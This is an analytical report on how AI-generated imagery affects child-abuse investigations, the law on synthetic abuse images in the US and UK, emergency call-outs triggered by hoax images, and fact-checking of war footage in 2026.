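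The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has published several versions of its figures. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 491 reports with realistic AI-generated abuse imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. The 2025 reports contained 8,029 criminal images and videos. The IWF counts another 82 items, such as drawings and cartoons, separately because a different British law covers them.

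Of the 8,029 items, 3,443 were videos, which leaves 4,586 still images. In its figures for the first half of 2026, however, the IWF gave the 2025 total as 4,512 images. The difference of 74 may come from later corrections or a slightly different way of counting. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares 6,310 images in those six months with 4,512 in the whole previous year. The increase is 40% on that total and 38% on 4,586, so the discrepancy barely affects the trend. The 6,310 figure is not comparable with 8,029 because it covers only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes in a summary of the Guardian's report.

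| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 6,990 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 (later given as 4,512) | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | not in this count |

The 2024 figure for stills is derived by subtraction from the IWF's two-year total of 15,036 items. If it is right, the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025 while videos went from almost none to thousands. That would fit with the IWF's analysts having seen people move from making stills to making video. It would also mean that the 6,310 images in the record half-year of 2026 followed an unusually low year and were slightly fewer than in all of 2024. The pace has still risen sharply, because those images arrived in half the time.

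These counts cover only what the IWF found, which depends partly on where its analysts looked and what the public sent in. They probably also miss some AI material. According to *Harm without limits*, analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, although Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) says they also do so when there are obvious visual mistakes. Either way, they count a convincing synthetic picture without any of these signs as a photograph.

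With those reservations, AI material is still a small share of the IWF's work. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery for the year. The 491 AI reports are about 0.16% of that total. The share of images may differ, because one report can lead to many files.

Some police see far more AI-generated material. It accounts for over 10% of the abuse tips that reach Sør-Øst, which receives more tips about such material than any other Norwegian district. None of these agencies has a queue like the earlier example, in which nine in ten items were fake. Most of the material they receive still appears to show real children, and for now the greater danger may be that staff start to doubt that the children are real.

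### NCMEC's AI total and the Amazon reports

NCMEC's figures seem to tell a more dramatic story. It counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Few of the reports in that last total concern newly generated pictures. NCMEC's own breakdown, in which every figure is a minimum, runs as follows:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1,100,000 |
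| Other companies' scans of AI training data | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it from an uploaded file and a written prompt | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no prompt included | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual conversations with chatbots | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but its role unclear | 133,000, later 200,000 |

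The higher figure in the last row, 200,000 unclear reports, comes from a later version of NCMEC's page *Generative AI*. This figure is probably the better one, because with it the rows add up to almost exactly 1.5 million. With 133,000, they fall about 70,000 short.

An AI model learns from training data, a huge collection of pictures and text. Amazon scanned training data from outside sources against hashes of known abuse images and reported the matches. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* quotes Amazon's statement that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The matches were, at most, old photographs of real victims.

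Many of the reports may have been false matches. An Amazon spokesperson said that the company had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" and that a high percentage of the matches were wrong, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon wanted to avoid missing anything, which is reasonable, and the earlier cost calculation supports a loose setting when a miss would be very serious. However, that calculation assumes that whoever chooses the setting also checks the results, whereas Amazon chose the setting and the reports went to NCMEC.

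The reports also gave police nothing to investigate. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they did not include the file, its hash, or where Amazon had found the match. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 that it would not have enough information for actionable reports.

Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for new synthetic pictures, old photographs in training data and users' written requests. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times reported the total under a headline about a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a US Senate bill cited the article. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working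 on a more detailed form, but that any form depends on what companies choose to enter.

So police could act on none of Amazon's 1.1 million reports, nearly three-quarters of the AI total. It is unclear how many of the remaining 400,000 or so they could act on, because NCMEC hasn't published how many AI reports were referrals and how many were informational. The most promising are probably the 182,000 in which a user possessed, made or tried to make such material, since police at least have a person to look for. By early 2026, NCMEC was seeing significant improvements in Amazon's reporting, with more reports that police could use.

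### Lost time, measured and feared

Most claims that synthetic images divert investigators are warnings about what could happen. In 2024, ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* described officials' worry that investigators would waste time looking for children who don't exist. In its 2026 report, the IWF warns that the volume of images could overwhelm police and reporting systems. It also states, as do Ó Ciardha and colleagues, that having to tell real images from synthetic ones already delays help for children in danger, but neither source gives a figure for the delay.

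NCMEC, the IWF and Norway's national criminal investigation service, Kripos, have published counts of reports, files or cases. None has published how many staff hours it lost to synthetic images, or how many searches turned out to be for a child who did not exist.

NCMEC's figures allow a rough estimate of how much labelling time AI-generated files take up. Its staff labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025 and had categorised about 158,000 as AI-generated over three years. Even if all 158,000 had arrived in 2025, they would be about 1% of that year's labelled files. If each took ten times as long as an ordinary file, they would take up about a tenth of the analysts' labelling time. The estimate leaves out synthetic files that nobody recognised and the searches that police carried out afterwards, where a single mistake could waste days.

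The Amazon episode is the largest AI-related burden anyone has counted, and it did not involve realistic fakes. Even in this case, the number of reports is a poor guide to the time lost. The reports had no files attached for analysts to examine, so each may have taken very little effort.

Portland's 20% doesn't measure diversion either. Richardson described too many tips and too few detectives, and some of those tips would have gone unread even without AI. In Norway, the office of the director of public prosecutions inspected the Kripos section for child sexual abuse. Riksadvokaten's *Inspeksjon av Kripos seksuelle overgrep mot barn* (2026) records that criminals' use of AI, including to make synthetic abuse material, was heavily affecting the section's field. But it also records that staff in one of the section's units thought their capacity for analysis was good, which suggests that the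 unit was not yet overwhelmed.

Collecting better evidence would not be difficult. For each unmatched file, an agency could record how many minutes the first decision took, how many days any search took, and what it finally concluded about the child. It could also re-examine a few dismissed files at random to estimate how many real children its staff had missed.

### Detectors and other responses

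The US Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Crimes Center gave Hive, a San Francisco company, a $150,000 contract for a trial of its AI-detection tool, James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025. The aim was to focus investigators' time on cases with real victims. The heavily redacted contract filing did not show how often the tool would be wrong on child abuse images.

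A small error rate could do a lot of damage here because real images are so common. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the 13.9 million unique images NCMEC received in 2025, up to 139,000 real pictures would be labelled AI-generated. That is nearly as many files as NCMEC's staff identified as AI-generated in three years. Most of the image detectors in the earlier tests wrongly flagged far more than 1% of real images once researchers had set them to catch modern fakes.

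The same tool makes more sense on the computer of a suspect whom police already know to be generating images. Most of the pictures there may be synthetic, so a flag is more likely to be correct, and officers can check it against the programs and prompts on the same computer. They should still use the tool only to decide which pictures to examine first, not to exclude any, because a picture correctly flagged as synthetic may still depict a real child, such as the suspect's niece.

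Kripos's published account describes no equivalent shortcut. The section watches police records, criminal cases and open sources for new threats to children. By mid-October 2026 Kripos had registered 395 cases of AI-generated abuse material, more than in all of 2025. The Norwegian police want changes in the law, better technical measures and more responsibility from technology companies. Elsewhere, governments are changing what prosecutors must prove about synthetic images, and Britain plans to let bodies such as the IWF test AI models for this misuse. Even with these changes, an officer with an unmatched picture would still have to find out whether a child needs help.

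Better labels from companies would save work at an earlier stage. A company that runs an image generator can check whether its own service made a picture, and could report this much more reliably than any detector. The gain may be limited, though, because according to the IWF, offenders who generate this material prefer open-source models that run on their own computers, and users of some of their forums warn against online services because those might keep records.

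## Laws that spare prosecutors from proving a child is real

American prosecutors usually cannot name the child in an abuse image, so they ask the jury to infer from the picture that the child is real. This worked when such a picture could only be made by photographing a real child. Realistic computer images weaken the inference, and lawmakers have been trying to make up for this since 1996.

### Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition

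The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 banned any sexually explicit image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor, even if it was made without using a child. ("Child pornography" is the term in US statutes for what police and charities now call child sexual abuse material.) A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the ban, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*.

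The government defended the law partly by arguing that offenders use such pictures to persuade children to take part in abuse. In its 2001 brief for *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Department of Justice also argued that under a law covering only real children, prosecutors must prove that the child is real. Once a computer can make a picture that looks the same, the picture alone no longer proves this, and a defendant who owns photographs of real abuse can seek an acquittal by claiming they might be computer-generated. The government wanted to ban both kinds of picture so that prosecutors would not have to prove the child was real.

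In the 1990s, a defendant called Kimbrough argued that prosecutors had to prove that each picture showed an actual minor and not an adult whom software had made to look like one. They defeated him with a careful cross-examination and by bringing to court some of the original magazines from which the pictures had been scanned. The Justice Department warned that this approach would not work for long, because new pictures would not predate the software.

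In April 2002 the Court struck down the ban. Justice Kennedy wrote for five of the nine justices that the government may ban pictures of real children because making them is itself abuse. A picture made without a child records no crime, so the constitutional right to free speech protects it unless it is obscene. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinions, he said the government's argument about proof "turns the First Amendment upside down" because it would justify banning lawful speech to catch unlawful speech that looks like it.

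As a fallback, the government asked the Court to treat the 1996 law as merely shifting the burden of proof, because it gave some defendants an affirmative defence, which the accused must prove. Kennedy replied that if proof was hard for the government, it would be at least as hard for an innocent owner, since someone who did not make a picture may have no way of finding out who is in it. The defence was also incomplete, as it did not cover possession or computer-generated images. Kennedy left open whether a complete defence could save such a law.

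The other justices disagreed mainly about how long Congress should have to wait before regulating synthetic images. Justice Thomas agreed with the result because the government could not name one defendant whom a jury had acquitted on the "computer-generated" argument. But he wrote that technology might make the laws against real abuse images impossible to enforce, and that Congress should then be free to regulate synthetic ones narrowly. Justice O'Connor would have upheld the ban on computer-generated images if it covered only those virtually indistinguishable from real children. She cited the lifelike characters in the 2001 film *Final Fantasy* as a reason to take the government's concern seriously. Chief Justice Rehnquist thought the Court should defer to Congress's finding that enforcement would soon be "all but impossible".

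### The PROTECT Act of 2003

Within a year, Congress had the kind of evidence that Thomas had found missing. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *The PROTECT Act of 2003* (2003), cited one case in which a judge acquitted a defendant on one set of images after the ruling, and two in which judges let defendants withdraw guilty pleas. Prosecutors around the country told NCMEC that they would drop pending cases unless it could identify the children, and they dropped many. Congress found that almost all defendants now raised the argument and that each case took far more resources than before, but it gave no figures for either claim.

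Congress also found no substantial evidence that anyone was trading images made without abusing real children. The defence that an image involved no real child was therefore nearly always false, but prosecutors still had to spend time answering it.

The PROTECT Act responded in three main ways. First, it replaced "appears to be" with a narrower term, "indistinguishable." The law now covers a digital or computer-generated image if an ordinary person looking at it would conclude that it shows an actual minor. Jurors can apply this test by looking at the picture. The definition of "indistinguishable," which was still in the U.S. Code in February 2026, excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. It is looser than the meaning used in earlier sections, because an image can meet it even if an expert or a detector could easily identify the image as synthetic.

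Second, the Act gave defendants a broader defence, which was still in the U.S. Code in August 2026. A defendant escapes conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image, and the defence now covers possession and computer-generated pictures. He must notify the prosecution at least 10 days before trial and describe any expert evidence he plans to use. The defence is not available for charges over an altered picture of an identifiable child, such as a school photograph made sexual with AI.

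The committee justified shifting the burden of proof by arguing that people who make or collect such pictures are more likely than a prosecutor to know where they came from. That is convincing for someone who generated the picture and still has the prompt, but much less so for someone who downloaded it from a stranger, as Kennedy pointed out.

Third, the Act created a separate offence for obscene images of child sexual abuse, including drawings, and stated that the minor need not exist. To find a work obscene, a jury must decide that it appeals, as a whole, to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex, that it is patently offensive by community standards, and that it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Prosecutors who use this offence don't have to prove that the child is real, but they do have to prove obscenity, and they can lose. The committee cited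 the case behind the Supreme Court's 1982 ruling on child pornography, in which the jury had acquitted the seller of films of real boys on every obscenity charge.

### United States v. Anderegg

The obscenity offence is now central to the most important American case on AI-generated abuse images. In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user who had sent a minor's account apparently AI-generated images and an explanation of how he had made them with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. According to a court filing reported by The Independent, his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many depicting child sexual abuse.

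Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg under the obscenity provision with producing, distributing and possessing images that they conceded depict no actual child, and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit agreed with the judge on 25 August 2026. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion.

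The court relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 ruling that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material in his own home. In 1990 the Supreme Court made an exception for pictures of real children, to protect the victims. The government wanted a similar exception for synthetic pictures, arguing that realistic fakes make prosecutions over real images harder and that investigators would have to search for children who do not exist while real ones wait. The judges admitted to "some misgivings", but answered that the Supreme Court had already rejected the argument about telling real and synthetic pictures apart in a 2002 ruling, and that only the Supreme Court could reverse itself.

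Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. They noted that, according to some experts, the day Thomas had predicted may have arrived, but they found the record insufficient to evaluate such questions. Anderegg's prosecution is a poor illustration of the problem, because nobody had trouble establishing how he made the pictures after he had allegedly explained it himself.

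The protection is narrow because anyone who has such a picture either made it or got it from somebody else, and the ruling leaves charges for production and distribution in place. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), another federal appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the child is real or fictional. That decision is compatible with the earlier ruling, which concerns keeping the material at home rather than receiving it.

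The charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor survived the appeal. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) predicted in September that the case would probably reach the Supreme Court. In November, Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) was still urging the justices to clarify the law. For now, the ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

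### State laws

Most American child abuse prosecutions take place in state courts, under laws each state writes for itself. By 2001, some states already had laws covering people who only appeared to be minors, and a Justice Department brief that year listed Minnesota, Missouri, Delaware and Arizona among them. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, an article in the journal of the National Association of Attorneys General, warns that generative AI raises problems lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws.

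It is unclear whether any state still requires proof of a real child in every case. The campaign group Enough Abuse lists states that criminalise "AI-generated or computer-edited" material, but a state could make the list by banning edited photographs of real children, even if it does not ban wholly synthetic pictures.

The Supreme Court's 2002 ruling also binds the states, so the wording of a state's law doesn't settle whether it can be enforced. If a state bans wholly synthetic images without requiring obscenity, a court may strike the law down. If the law does require obscenity, defendants may now argue, as in *Anderegg*, that the First Amendment protects possession at home. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) suggests that Texas law could face this challenge.

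### The British rule

In 1994, the UK Parliament added "pseudo-photographs" to the Protection of Children Act 1978, which covers England and Wales. A pseudo-photograph is an image, made by computer graphics or in any other way, that appears to be a photograph. If it gives the impression that the person shown is a child, the law treats it as showing a child, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the child is real. Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar rules.

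The prosecution must still show that the image is indecent, but it need not prove that the image is obscene or that the child is real. Possession at home is a crime. A defendant may argue that he had a legitimate reason to have the picture, or that he had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was. It is no defence that the child never existed. Parliament could pass such a law because British courts cannot strike down its Acts for restricting speech.

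| Law | What prosecutors must show about the picture | Does it help the defendant that no child was used? |
|---|---|---|
| US, real child | Its maker used a real child | Yes, the charge fails |
| US, "indistinguishable" image | An ordinary person would think it shows a real minor | Yes, if the defendant proves it |
| US, altered picture of an identifiable child | It appears to show that child in sexual conduct | No |
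| US, obscenity offence | It shows a minor in sexual conduct and is obscene | Only for possession at home, under *Anderegg* |
| UK, pseudo-photograph | It looks like an indecent photograph of a child | No |

### The free speech objection

In 2002, Kennedy worried mainly that the American ban was too broad. Its wording could have applied to films such as *Traffic* and *American Beauty*, in which teenage characters have sexual encounters, and even to a Renaissance painting. Ann Brick, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, said the law punished "the expression of ideas" instead of the abuse of children, according to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech*.

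Rehnquist replied that both films were released, and won Academy Awards, while the ban was in force. The later laws are also narrower. A serious film seems unlikely to fall under the obscenity test, and the "indistinguishable" definition applies only to graphic material. But the Congressional Research Service (2008) notes that the PROTECT Act would again ban some images that are neither obscene nor made with a real child. Three senators on the committee also doubted that the whole bill was constitutional.

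A harder version of the objection is that punishing someone for a picture that involved no child punishes him for his thoughts. Liu argues that the Court was wrong to disregard indirect harm to children, such as the use of these pictures in grooming. Kennedy had answered that the state can punish the grooming itself. The Seventh Circuit judges reviewed the research on whether looking at such pictures leads people to abuse children and found it inconclusive.

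Generative AI has given supporters of these laws a newer argument. Researchers found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators, so a synthetic image may derive partly from images of real victims. The concurring judges in *Anderegg* cited this finding and suggested that the market for synthetic images could affect demand for real ones as training material. The argument seems strongest for output from generators that offenders have trained on images of a particular victim. With a general-purpose model, it is much harder to trace an output to any one child.

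AI also weakens part of the case for shifting the burden of proof. In 2003 Congress expected realistic synthetic images to remain prohibitively expensive for the foreseeable future, so a rule presuming that the child in an image was real would seldom be wrong. But Anderegg allegedly made such images on a laptop. As synthetic images become more common, the presumption will be wrong more often, and some of the people it affects will have downloaded images whose origin they cannot prove.

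### Time saved at trial and time spent searching

How much work these rules save depends on the stage of the case. Suppose prosecutors bring 100 possession cases, and an expert needs three days to show that the child in each is real. If prosecutors must prove this every time, the expert work takes 300 days. If defendants have to raise the issue and only 10 do, it takes about 30 days, and under the British rule it takes none. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones, but the saving could be large if defendants do raise the argument in almost every case.

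Suppose 20 of the 100 cases include a picture of a child whom nobody has identified. Police have 20 possible searches to make under all three rules. Even if a jury can convict without knowing whether the child exists, an officer still has to consider that when deciding whether to search.

A weakness in the government's argument in *Anderegg* is that making it a crime to keep synthetic images at home would not help investigators identify them. The ban might deter some people from making such images, and so reduce the number police have to sort, but the government would need evidence of that effect.

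Easier convictions could indirectly help or hinder efforts to identify the children in the pictures. In 2002 prosecutors were asking NCMEC to identify children to save their cases, and some of those children may already have been safe. Dropping the requirement to prove that a child is real frees specialists to work on children who may still be in danger. But it also removes one reason to find out who a child is, and an overloaded unit could be tempted to close the file once the man who had the pictures has pleaded guilty.

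## Hoax images that send out emergency crews

A hoax about an emergency usually names a place, because nobody could respond to it otherwise. Unlike police looking for an abused child, who often have a picture but no address, whoever receives the hoax can send a crew to check. The visit exposes the hoax but takes up the crew's time.

### The Lancaster bridge, December 2025

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in north-west England. A picture then appeared on social media that seemed to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, which carries the West Coast Main Line. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks and bridges, learned of the picture at 00:30 and stopped trains across the bridge for safety inspections. It had fully reopened the line by about 02:00 (Toase and O'Neill, *Trains cancelled over fake bridge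 collapse image*, BBC).

The hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to Network Rail, although headlines reported cancellations. Network Rail stopped or slowed some of these trains directly, and many of the others were stuck behind earlier trains. Because the line is so long, the delays reached Scotland. Tony Miles, a railway expert, told the BBC that few passengers would have been affected, because the trains at that hour were mainly freight and sleeper services. He was more concerned that the inspection team's other work could suffer for days.

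Engineers found the bridge intact, according to *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS. A BBC reporter who went there also saw no damage. Another BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot, which flagged places that might have been manipulated. The chatbot's result is much weaker evidence, since a chatbot asked to find signs of editing may well find some in a genuine photograph. Two weeks later the picture's origin was still unverified, and British Transport Police had said they were not investigating.

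The rail minister, Lord Hendy, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). In such cases staff slow or stop trains and send someone to inspect, while also checking drivers' reports, CCTV and the sensors that monitor structures. Hendy did not say which of these checks cleared the bridge.

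### Why a suspected hoax still justified an inspection

Stopping the trains would have been right even if controllers had strongly suspected a hoax. Under the threshold given earlier, they should ignore the picture only if the probability that the bridge is sound exceeds D/(D + B), where B is the loss from stopping trains for a hoax and D is the loss from running them over a damaged bridge.

The cost of lorries hitting railway bridges is a rough guide to B. Network Rail (2018) counted about 1,800 such strikes a year. They halted trains for two hours on average and cost taxpayers £23 million a year, or about £12,800 per strike. Suppose B is £20,000, to allow for inflation and the inspectors' lost work. If a train crossing a bridge as badly damaged as the one in the picture has a one in five chance of an accident costing £100 million, D is £20 million.

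With those costs, the threshold is 99.9%. For a controller who is 99% sure of a hoax, ignoring the picture has an expected cost of £200,000 (1% of £20 million), compared with £19,800 (99% of £20,000) for stopping the trains. The accident figures are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If D were only £2 million, the threshold would still be 99%.

A detector probably wouldn't have helped. Suppose controllers thought there was a 5% chance of real damage and had the hypothetical detector from the 10,000-item queue, which flags 90% of fakes and 5% of real pictures. If it flagged the Lancaster picture, the chance of damage would fall to about 0.3%. That is about three times the 0.1% needed to justify an inspection, so controllers would still stop the trains.

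This calculation assumes that if the picture is fake, the bridge is undamaged. That can be wrong, as it was for the Minneapolis still. On 2 February 2026 a bridge under construction in China's Jiangsu province fell into a river and killed five people. A video posted the next day, supposedly showing the collapse, drew more than 10,000 likes, and a local television station used parts of it in a news segment. Annie Lab's *False* (2026), a fact-check from Hong Kong, concludes that the clip was probably AI-generated from a photograph taken during the bridge's construction.

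### When hoaxes keep coming

Suppose eight pictures of damaged bridges arrive on a stormy night, only one is genuine, and the only crew nearby can inspect four bridges before morning. Each picture has a one in eight chance of being real, far above the one in a thousand that justifies an inspection. But if the crew cannot tell which picture is genuine, it has a 50% chance of not reaching the damaged bridge by morning.

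Passengers are safe as long as the trains stay stopped. However, a closure that costs £20,000 in the middle of the night costs far more once it runs into the morning rush, and the threshold moves with the cost:

| Cost of stopping trains for a hoax | How sure staff must be of a hoax to ignore it |
|---|---|
| £1,000, if a camera settles it in minutes | 99.995% |
| £20,000, for one inspection at night | 99.9% |
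| £500,000, if the line waits hours for a crew | 97.6% |

In the bottom row, a picture that staff think is 98% likely to be a hoax no longer justifies keeping the line shut. Staff would reopen it, and for two in every hundred such pictures they would send trains over a damaged bridge. They would face this choice even if they estimated every probability correctly, because there are now so many hoaxes that keeping the line shut for each picture would cause too much disruption.

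Tired or hurried crews may also miss real damage. On 31 December 2015 a driver reported a track defect on Lamington Viaduct, on the Scottish part of the same main line. Trains crossed slowly until a maintenance team found "no significant track defects" and Network Rail lifted the speed restriction. A train then crossed at about 110 mph, and the team saw the track move. Floodwater had washed away the riverbed under one pier, and divers later found a metre-deep hole beneath its foundations. Britain's rail regulator, ORR (2020), said a derailment could have killed people and found that staff hadn't known their safety duties in extreme weather. No hoax was involved, but a team with six more bridges to visit would presumably be more likely to look only at the track.

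### The homeless intruder prank

Police responding to a reported intruder cannot pause the danger while they check a picture, as a rail operator can by stopping trains. In autumn 2025, teenagers in several countries began photographing rooms at home, using an AI tool to add a homeless man, and sending the pictures to their parents. Because these were edits of new photos, they showed the family's own sofa and curtains, and a reverse image search would have found nothing.

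Police1's *‘AI homeless man prank’* reports that the prank led to two emergency calls in Round Rock, Texas, and one in Poole, England. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, investigated three incidents, according to Najib's *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank* (2025). Staffordshire Police, also in England, reported an increase in calls and said some pictures showed workmen instead of a homeless man. Irish police called the prank a waste of resources after sending officers to hoaxes, according to reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland* (2025).

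These numbers are tiny compared with the usual volume of emergency calls. Dorset Police received 111,312 in 2020/21, and only 21% were emergencies, according to Planet Radio's *Dorset Police issue advice as less than a quarter of 999 calls*. But many of the non-emergency calls were accidental, and those mostly take up an operator's time. A report of a stranger in the house with a child sends officers out at once. Police in Yonkers, New York, said their officers drove to these calls with lights and sirens until somebody admitted the joke. They warned that officers who arrived before then might rush into the home to seize a man who wasn't there, which could endanger the family.

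Parents can make the easiest check themselves. BBC's *Police issue warning over AI homeless man prank* reports that Dorset Police asked anyone who receives such a picture to try to make sure it isn't a prank before dialling 999. A phone call home takes a minute, but the person who answers may be the prankster, who can keep up the story, and a child who really is hiding from an intruder may not dare to answer. A neighbour or a home camera would be a better source. A parent who cannot reach anyone quickly should ring the police because the emergency may be real, which is also why Network Rail stopped its trains.

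Police dispatchers in Lawrence, Kansas, took a call from a woman who said a man was holding a gun to her mother's head and demanding money. She had received a call from her mother's number and heard what sounded like her mother's voice. City of Lawrence's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Hit Lawrence* (2025) reports that the mother wasn't answering her phone, so officers used a location-sharing app to track it to her workplace. They were about to surround the building when the phone moved, and police then spotted her car on the road with a man and a woman inside. Tracking the phone let police find the mother within a single call-out, but the man in the car matched what the false story would have led them to expect.

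Penalties might reduce hoaxes. Police1 cites a Massachusetts law that allows up to two and a half years in jail or a $1,000 fine for false emergency calls. But these pranks don't fit such laws well, because the person who calls the police usually believes the report, and the teenager who made the picture may not have called anyone.

### Collapse videos in China

Wu and colleagues cite a news report that the publisher of the labelled video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, described earlier, was detained for six days. They don't mention an emergency call-out. Despite the label, someone worried about a relative on the bridge would have wanted to hear from a person who could see the bridge.

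In another Chinese case, a man posted an AI-generated video on 26 April 2026, just before a national holiday, showing tourists falling from a broken glass bridge at Zhangjiajie, a mountain resort. Residents and tourists phoned the site to ask whether the bridge had collapsed, according to a police notice, 视界网's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026). Staff at the site could see that it hadn't, so checking took almost no effort, but they had to repeat the answer to every caller.

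Chongqing also had a real disaster on 17 July 2026, when a mountainside collapsed in Pengshui county, brought down several blocks of flats and trapped people. *“公交车从南沙大桥上冲出”系AI生成的假视频* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese rumour-checking service 中国互联网联合辟谣平台, reports that a man then posted footage of it as a collapse in Xipeng, a different part of the municipality. A perfect AI detector would have classified his video as genuine, and a crew sent to Xipeng would have found no collapse. Someone who distrusted collapse videos from Chongqing after the bridge hoax might also have dismissed the real footage from Pengshui.

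### The "Cat in the Hat" images

In August 2026, pictures of a sinister figure resembling Dr Seuss's Cat in the Hat, lurking in streets and driveways, spread on Facebook. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… Seuss-pect* mentions Limerick among the places shown. On 20 August, police in Wexford, in south-east Ireland, reassured residents that videos of the character stalking homes were AI-generated (Cunningham, 2026, *‘Cat in the Hat’ stalking Wexford residents is AI-generated, gardaí say*). British police forces issued similar denials. According to gen-ai.news' *Photos of ‘Cat in the Hat Serial Killer’ Are AI-Generated, Police Say* (2026), one statement read, "Cat in the Hat was not in your driveway."

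A public denial takes much less police time than a visit to every driveway, and it reaches people who haven't called yet. It works best when the claim is false in every case. Police could safely say that the pictures were fake, but they could not rule out that somebody would later put on a costume and stand in a garden. A caller who has seen a figure in person therefore still needs a different response from one who has seen a post.

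By mid-September the craze had reached the United States, where some people combined the images with threats. Police arrested or charged several teenagers, and schools increased security, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Turned the Cat in the Hat Into a Horror Threat* (2026). It no longer mattered much that the cat was synthetic, because police had to find out who had sent each threat and whether that person could carry it out, which they could not learn by analyzing the picture.

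### Checking the place instead of the picture

Emergency services can often check the place shown in an image more easily than the image itself, because they already have people and equipment there. Train drivers pass every few minutes on busy lines, and a resort has staff beside its bridge. Their reports also establish whether anyone is in danger, which matters most. These checks don't become less reliable as image generators improve, because an engineer can confirm that a bridge is sound without knowing anything about AI.

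The gain is largest when a quick check replaces a slow one. If staff can identify a false alarm by camera in minutes, they can follow up even very doubtful reports without sending a crew. However, a camera may show little at half past midnight, or when the damage is under water, as it was at Lamington.

Extra pictures of reported damage are a poor substitute for inspecting the site. If ten callers have all seen the same post, their calls provide no more evidence than one call would. Photographs of the damage from several angles used to be better evidence, but Wu and colleagues point out that some generators can now keep people and objects consistent across many images. They conclude that agreement between pictures made from the same reference images is only weak corroboration.

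An engineer can confirm in one visit that a bridge is standing, but checking a claim on the ground takes more work when it covers a large area or a moving person. In April 2026 a man in Qinghai, in western China, used AI to make a picture of himself in the Yellow River, to frighten his wife into thinking he was attempting suicide. Police launched a full-scale search, according to OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026). Searchers could have spent days on the river without proving that he wasn't in it, so the quickest way to end the search was to find him alive somewhere else.

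## How fact-checkers choose what to check

A fact-checker in London or Toronto cannot send an engineer to look at a bombed building in Iran. They usually have to work from footage that somebody else shot, comparing it with maps, satellite pictures and other footage.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 put fact-checkers under great strain. By 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, thought the war might already have produced more viral AI-generated videos and images than any earlier conflict. *AI on the frontlines*, Eurovision News Spotlight's round-up of checks by European public broadcasters, quotes him.

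### Two videos from Minab

On the first day of the war an airstrike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said it killed at least 165 people, many of them pupils. A video soon circulated of a crowd outside a smoking, partly collapsed building. The journalist Nilo Tabrizy explains how she checked it in New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026). (The IRGC is the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.)

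She began by looking for the first upload. She took screenshots from several points in the video and ran them through reverse image searches on Google, Bing and Yandex, which found no copy from before 28 February. The video was therefore unlikely to be recycled footage of an older attack.

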